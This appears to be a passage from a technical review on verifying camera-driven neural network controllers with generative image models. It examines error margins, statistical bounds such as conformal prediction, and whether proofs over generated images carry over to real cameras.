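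Sensor noise is also hard to bound. If it follows a normal distribution, it has no upper limit, so the only ε that covers every image is close to the largest distance possible between two images. An engineer has to choose a smaller limit and accept a small chance that the noise will exceed it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the taxiing controller receives one 128-pixel image per second. The limit then has to be about six standard deviations, or 0.06 per pixel, for the noise to exceed it less than once in 1,000 hours. That is more than twice the level at which Julian and colleagues' worst-case noise became dangerous.

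Sampling can support a weaker version of the theorem, because the induction also works for a single run. The vehicle stays inside the computed set at least until the camera produces an uncovered image, meaning one that is not within ε of any generated image. If a share q of the images in K-step runs is uncovered, the vehicle leaves the set in at most a share Kq of those runs.

For example, if 10,000 independent images are all covered, q is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. Over 20 steps, at most 0.6% of runs would then contain an uncovered image. If the verifier had also proved 1,900 of 2,000 sampled starts safe with the margin included, at least 91.4% of starts would be safe with the real camera, compared with 92.0% under the full premise. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is 90%. Over 200 steps the deduction grows to 6 percentage points. Over an hour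 at 20 images per second it exceeds 100, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Unlike the theorem, this version also depends on the controller. The share q must hold for the images the camera takes while this particular controller is driving, and a new controller may take the vehicle to states where coverage is worse.

### What the margin lets back in

The generator was meant to exclude arbitrary pixel changes from the proof, but the margin ε lets some back in. The best taxiing generator that Akinwande and colleagues tested had a typical error of 0.032 per pixel, or a distance of 0.36 over 128 pixels. Better latent values might bring some images closer, but ε has to cover the image with the largest error, so 0.36 may well be too small.

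A margin of 0.36 allows every pixel to change by 0.032 in any pattern, including Julian and colleagues' worst-case noise. With this margin, a verifier probably could not prove their controller safe from the starting state they used. That failure would be little evidence of how the controller behaves on ordinary camera images, which rarely contain such noise.

Larger images make this worse. For the drone's 64 by 64 images, a mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a distance of about 2. Within that distance, four pixels could switch from black to white, or a patch of 10 by 10 pixels could change by 51 grey levels. A change within the margin could therefore hide a faint obstacle or add one.

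How the margin is written also matters. In the first preprint, Ma and colleagues write it as g(s, z) ± ε, which suggests a separate allowance for each pixel, but in the conference paper it is a distance between whole images. If ε is a Euclidean distance, the per-pixel version is still valid, because no single pixel can differ by more than the distance between the images. But with ε = 0.36, it would allow all 128 pixels to change by 92 grey levels at once.

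The margin also makes verification require more computation. The joined taxiing network has four inputs without the margin, but adding it lets each of the 128 pixels vary slightly on its own, so splitting the inputs into smaller pieces no longer helps much. The verifier then has to rely on its bounds, as it does in local robustness problems.

It isn't clear whether the published results include a margin. Neither the preprint nor the conference paper gives a value for ε, and neither mentions a margin when describing the verification runs. Ma and colleagues say only that α,β-CROWN bounds the model's output at each step and that the dynamics then give the next set of states. If the runs used no margin, the theorem extends their results to the camera only when ε = 0, meaning the generator can reproduce every real image exactly. Camera noise alone makes that impossible. The percentages would then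 be lower bounds on safety for the surrogate system.

This is unfortunate, because a margin would also help with another problem, which is that a controller trained on generated images can learn to rely on their peculiarities. Suppose the controller steers partly by a corner pixel that the generator brightens by 0.01 when the car moves left. With a margin of 0.02 per pixel, the proof has to cover images in which that cue is missing or reversed. The bounds would widen, and safety training would push the controller towards stronger cues such as the painted line.

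### Matching the command instead of the image

Most pixel errors hardly affect the steering, so covering all of them seems wasteful. Geng and colleagues train their generator partly to reproduce the controller's commands, which suggests a different premise, that for every state s and environment ω, some generated image g(s, z) leads to a command within η of the one the real image h(s, ω) produces. In symbols, |C(h(s, ω)) − C(g(s, z))| ≤ η for some z.

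The same induction then works with commands in place of images. At each step, the verifier computes the range of commands over the generated images, widens it by η at both ends, and applies the dynamics. Geng and colleagues don't carry out this calculation, but we can illustrate it with made-up values for the taxiing cell between 4.98 and 5.16 m from the centreline. A margin of 1° widens the original steering interval of −5° to −3° to −6° to −2°.

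| | No margin | Margin of 1° |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | −5° to −3° | −6° to −2° |
| Heading error after 1 s | −5.01° to −2.53° | −6.02° to −1.53° |
| Position after 1 s | 4.78 to 5.07 m | 4.73 to 5.11 m |
| Possible next cells | 18 | 30 |

The taxiing rule gives a steering error of 1° when the network misjudges the position by 0.5 m and the heading by 1.4° in the same direction. The margin adds two-thirds more successors here, so some proofs would fail. But the verifier needs no new inputs, and the margin allows worst-case pixel patterns only if the camera records them.

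The verifier's loose bounds can extend the proof to more real images. If a proof succeeded with the interval −5° to −3° for a cell, it holds for any real image in that cell whose command falls inside the interval, even if the generator could not have produced that command. A proof that bounds the command separately for each cell therefore provides a specification for real images, such as the 16,384 intervals in the proof by Katz and colleagues. A photograph taken in a known state can be checked against this specification by running the controller once, without searching for latent values.

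The proof now depends only on how far the real commands stray from a predicted range. An engineer could predict that range without the generator, for example by applying the steering rule to perfect estimates and using a wider margin. The generator is worthwhile if its predictions allow a smaller margin η. For instance, it can capture a tendency of the network to underestimate the distance near the runway's edge.

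The price is that η belongs to one controller. After retraining, the engineer has to measure it again.

### Why an average error is not a bound

Geng and colleagues report average command errors, which were as low as 0.013 for MountainCar. But the induction requires a limit that holds at every step, and an average can hide rare large errors in commands, just as it can in images.

An average error gives a weak probabilistic bound. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds m times its average at most 1/m of the time, so with an average error of 0.02, at most 10% of images have an error above 0.2. Summing this 10% bound over 20 steps gives 200%, so the inequality guarantees nothing about a whole run. The average also has to come from states the vehicle visits, but the training images for these generators come from states spread evenly over the state space.

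Even a true limit on the command error can be useless if the system amplifies errors. Suppose that a difference between two states grows or shrinks by a factor Λ at each step, and that the command error adds at most η to the next state. The gap D between the real and the surrogate run then satisfies

D_{t+1} ≤ Λ D_t + η

With η = 0.02 and Λ = 0.7, the gap never exceeds 0.07, because each step removes 30% of the previous gap. With Λ = 1.2, it can reach 3.7 after 20 steps. A car that steers back to its lane resembles the first case, while a pole balanced on a cart may be closer to the second.

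### Bounding the gap between whole runs

One can also measure this gap directly, as Geng and colleagues did in the first version of their study. They used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a sample of past errors to set a limit for the next one. Earlier, in *Bridging Dimensions*, Ruchkin and Geng (2024) pursued a similar goal by bounding how far a vision-based controller departs from an approximation of it.

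The method starts k pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair begin in the same random state, but one uses true images and the other uses generated ones. The score of a pair is the largest distance between the two runs at any step, where the distance adds up the differences in all the state variables. The engineer sorts the scores and takes the one in position

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the limit Δ, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 pairs and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. A new pair from the same distribution is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others, so its score is at most Δ with a probability of at least 95%. With 18 pairs or fewer, r is larger than k, and the method gives no limit.

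The verifier then computes the reachable sets with the generator and enlarges them by Δ. The surrogate run always stays inside the original sets, and the real run stays within Δ of the surrogate run with at least 95% probability, so the enlarged sets contain the real run with at least that probability. This argument requires no assumptions about individual images, and it accounts for any errors that accumulate over the run.

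The share of cells that the verifier could still prove varied greatly. The table shows this share among the cells where all 100 sampled runs with true images reached the goal.

| Benchmark | Limit Δ | Proved without Δ | Proved with Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| CartPole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

Geng and colleagues attribute the collapse in CartPole to the system's sensitivity to small errors. The way they apply the limit probably contributes too. The pole must be within 12° of vertical after 20 steps, and a limit of 0.093 radians narrows that range by 5.3° on each side. But Δ combines differences in quantities with different units into a single number, so a difference in the cart's position can narrow the range allowed for the pole's angle. Separate limits for each variable might be much less conservative.

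They also enlarge only the final set. That is enough for a requirement about the last step, but proving that a car never leaves its lane would require enlarging every set.

### What the 95% refers to

The probability applies to a random start from the whole starting region, not to each cell separately. The CartPole region has 3,600 cells, so if the starts are spread evenly, the 5% of runs that break the limit could include every run from 180 cells. Since the verifier proved at most 13% of the cells, the guarantee by itself would allow 38% of the starts in proved cells to fail.

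The experiments turned out far better than that. Across the 15,000 cells of the three benchmarks, whenever the verifier proved a cell, all 100 runs with true images in that cell succeeded, even without the enlargement. This is the best evidence in these studies that proofs over generated images can hold for the system those images imitate. However, the scenes were simple and had exactly one image per state, which is where a decoder is least likely to make errors.

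The 95% is also an average over possible samples of pairs. With 99 pairs, roughly one sample in ten would give a limit that holds for less than 92% of new runs. The new runs must come from the same distribution as the sample, so a limit measured on clear days gives no guarantee in fog.

Once an engineer has runs with the real camera, the proof adds little to what is known about the overall probability of failure. If 99 such runs all reach the goal, the direct calculation used for sampled starts shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 3.0% of starts fail. This calculation needs no generator or verifier. The proof is still useful because the same Δ works for several goals or unsafe regions, and the surrogate sets show where the system comes closest to failure.

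The later, action-guided version of the study drops the statistical step. Geng and colleagues state there that their certificates hold only for the surrogate loop, and they leave transfer to the real system for future work.

### Error rates instead of images

Another approach leaves images out of the proof. Engineers run the perception network on a set of labelled images and count how often it mistakes one state for another. They then analyse the loop as a random process in which the network makes these mistakes at the measured rates.

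In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues account for uncertainty in measured error rates by using *interval Markov decision processes*, which give each transition a range of probabilities. For example, if a network confuses left with right in 12 of 1,000 independent images, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.6% to 2.1%, and the analysis can use the worst rate in that range. Their guarantee also adapts to test conditions that differ from those in the original data. They tested the method on an artificial perception model with known error distributions and on a mountain-car benchmark, so its performance with photographs is an open question.

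The weak point of such models is that errors cluster. If errors were independent and occurred 2.1% of the time, the probability of five in a row would be about four in a billion. But if a shadow causes them and stays in view for five images, five in a row is almost as likely as one. A model can allow for this by including the shadow in its state, but only if someone knows that shadows matter.

### What has counted as real

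In nearly all these experiments, the "real" images come from a simulator such as X-Plane or CARLA. In the first version of Geng and colleagues' study, they are drawings from Gym, a collection of simple control exercises. The main exception is the set of 400 photographs for the scale car.

Two gaps therefore separate a generated image from a photograph. If a generated image is within ε₁ of a simulated one, and the simulated one is within ε₂ of the photograph, then the generated image is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the photograph. The experiments measure something like ε₁, usually as an average. They don't estimate ε₂, which would have to include all of X-Plane's errors in rendering wet concrete, lens flare and worn paint.

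One advantage of testing the theorem's premise in a simulator is that the engineer controls the weather and the light. A program can therefore search for the conditions that the generator reproduces worst, much as Julian and colleagues searched for damaging noise. The search can't prove that no worse conditions exist, but it is a much harder test than an average over random images.

The photographs of the miniature city are the only direct check against a physical camera, and the check is small. Ma and colleagues include all four settings in their test of the premise, but they don't say how many photographs they held out. Even if all 400 had been held out and independent, up to 0.75% of new photographs could lie farther from the generator's range than any of them. Ma and colleagues also left the scale car out of their picture comparisons because its images look similar to CARLA's. That similarity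 is plausible at 8 by 16 pixels, and it suggests that shrinking the images removes much of the difference between a simulator and a camera, though it may also remove details that a controller needs.

### What is such a proof worth?

Cai and colleagues take the most modest position. They say that proving a controller safe with the generator does not guarantee that it is safe in the real world, but they value the proofs as analysis that goes beyond simulation and testing.

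In their own benchmark, random simulations found collisions from 3,463 greyscale braking cells, and Akinwande and colleagues' complete analysis later raised the number only to 3,464. The proofs established that more than 6,000 other cells were collision-free, which simulation could only strongly suggest, but simulation had misjudged only one cell. A proof should add more when the latent box is wide and contains small regions that cause failures, because random simulation is likely to miss them.

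Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that their guarantee holds for the real system if the premise holds. A conditional guarantee is reasonable in a safety argument, since proofs about physical machines always rest on assumptions. But an assumption is useful only if someone can state it and check it. For example, an inspector can check with a ruler that lane markings are at least 10 cm wide. The assumption that every image is within ε of the generator's range, however, has no content until ε has a value, and then it needs evidence from images in every condition where the vehicle will drive.

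For these reasons, some researchers hold that only statistical assurance is possible for a real camera. Geng and colleagues took this view in their first version, choosing a statistical bound because the real system has no tractable description. Statistical checks can also continue while the system is running. *How safe am I given what I see?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) uses generative world models to predict, as an image-controlled system runs, the chance that it will stay safe.

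The statistical position seems right that the final claim about the vehicle can't be more certain than the samples allow. A verifier's proof applies to the generator, and only samples connect the generator to the real camera. But testing alone would take about three million hours of driving without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in a million hours, and a new version of the controller would need another three million.

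The theorem doesn't depend on the controller, which could help here because the images for testing the generator don't have to come from the controller's own runs. Human drivers could collect them, and the same images would work for every later controller whose reachable states they cover. A fleet of 1,000 cars recording for eight hours a day would gather three million hours in just over a year. This works only if the resulting ε is small enough for a verifier to include, and judging by the published pixel errors, it probably isn't yet.
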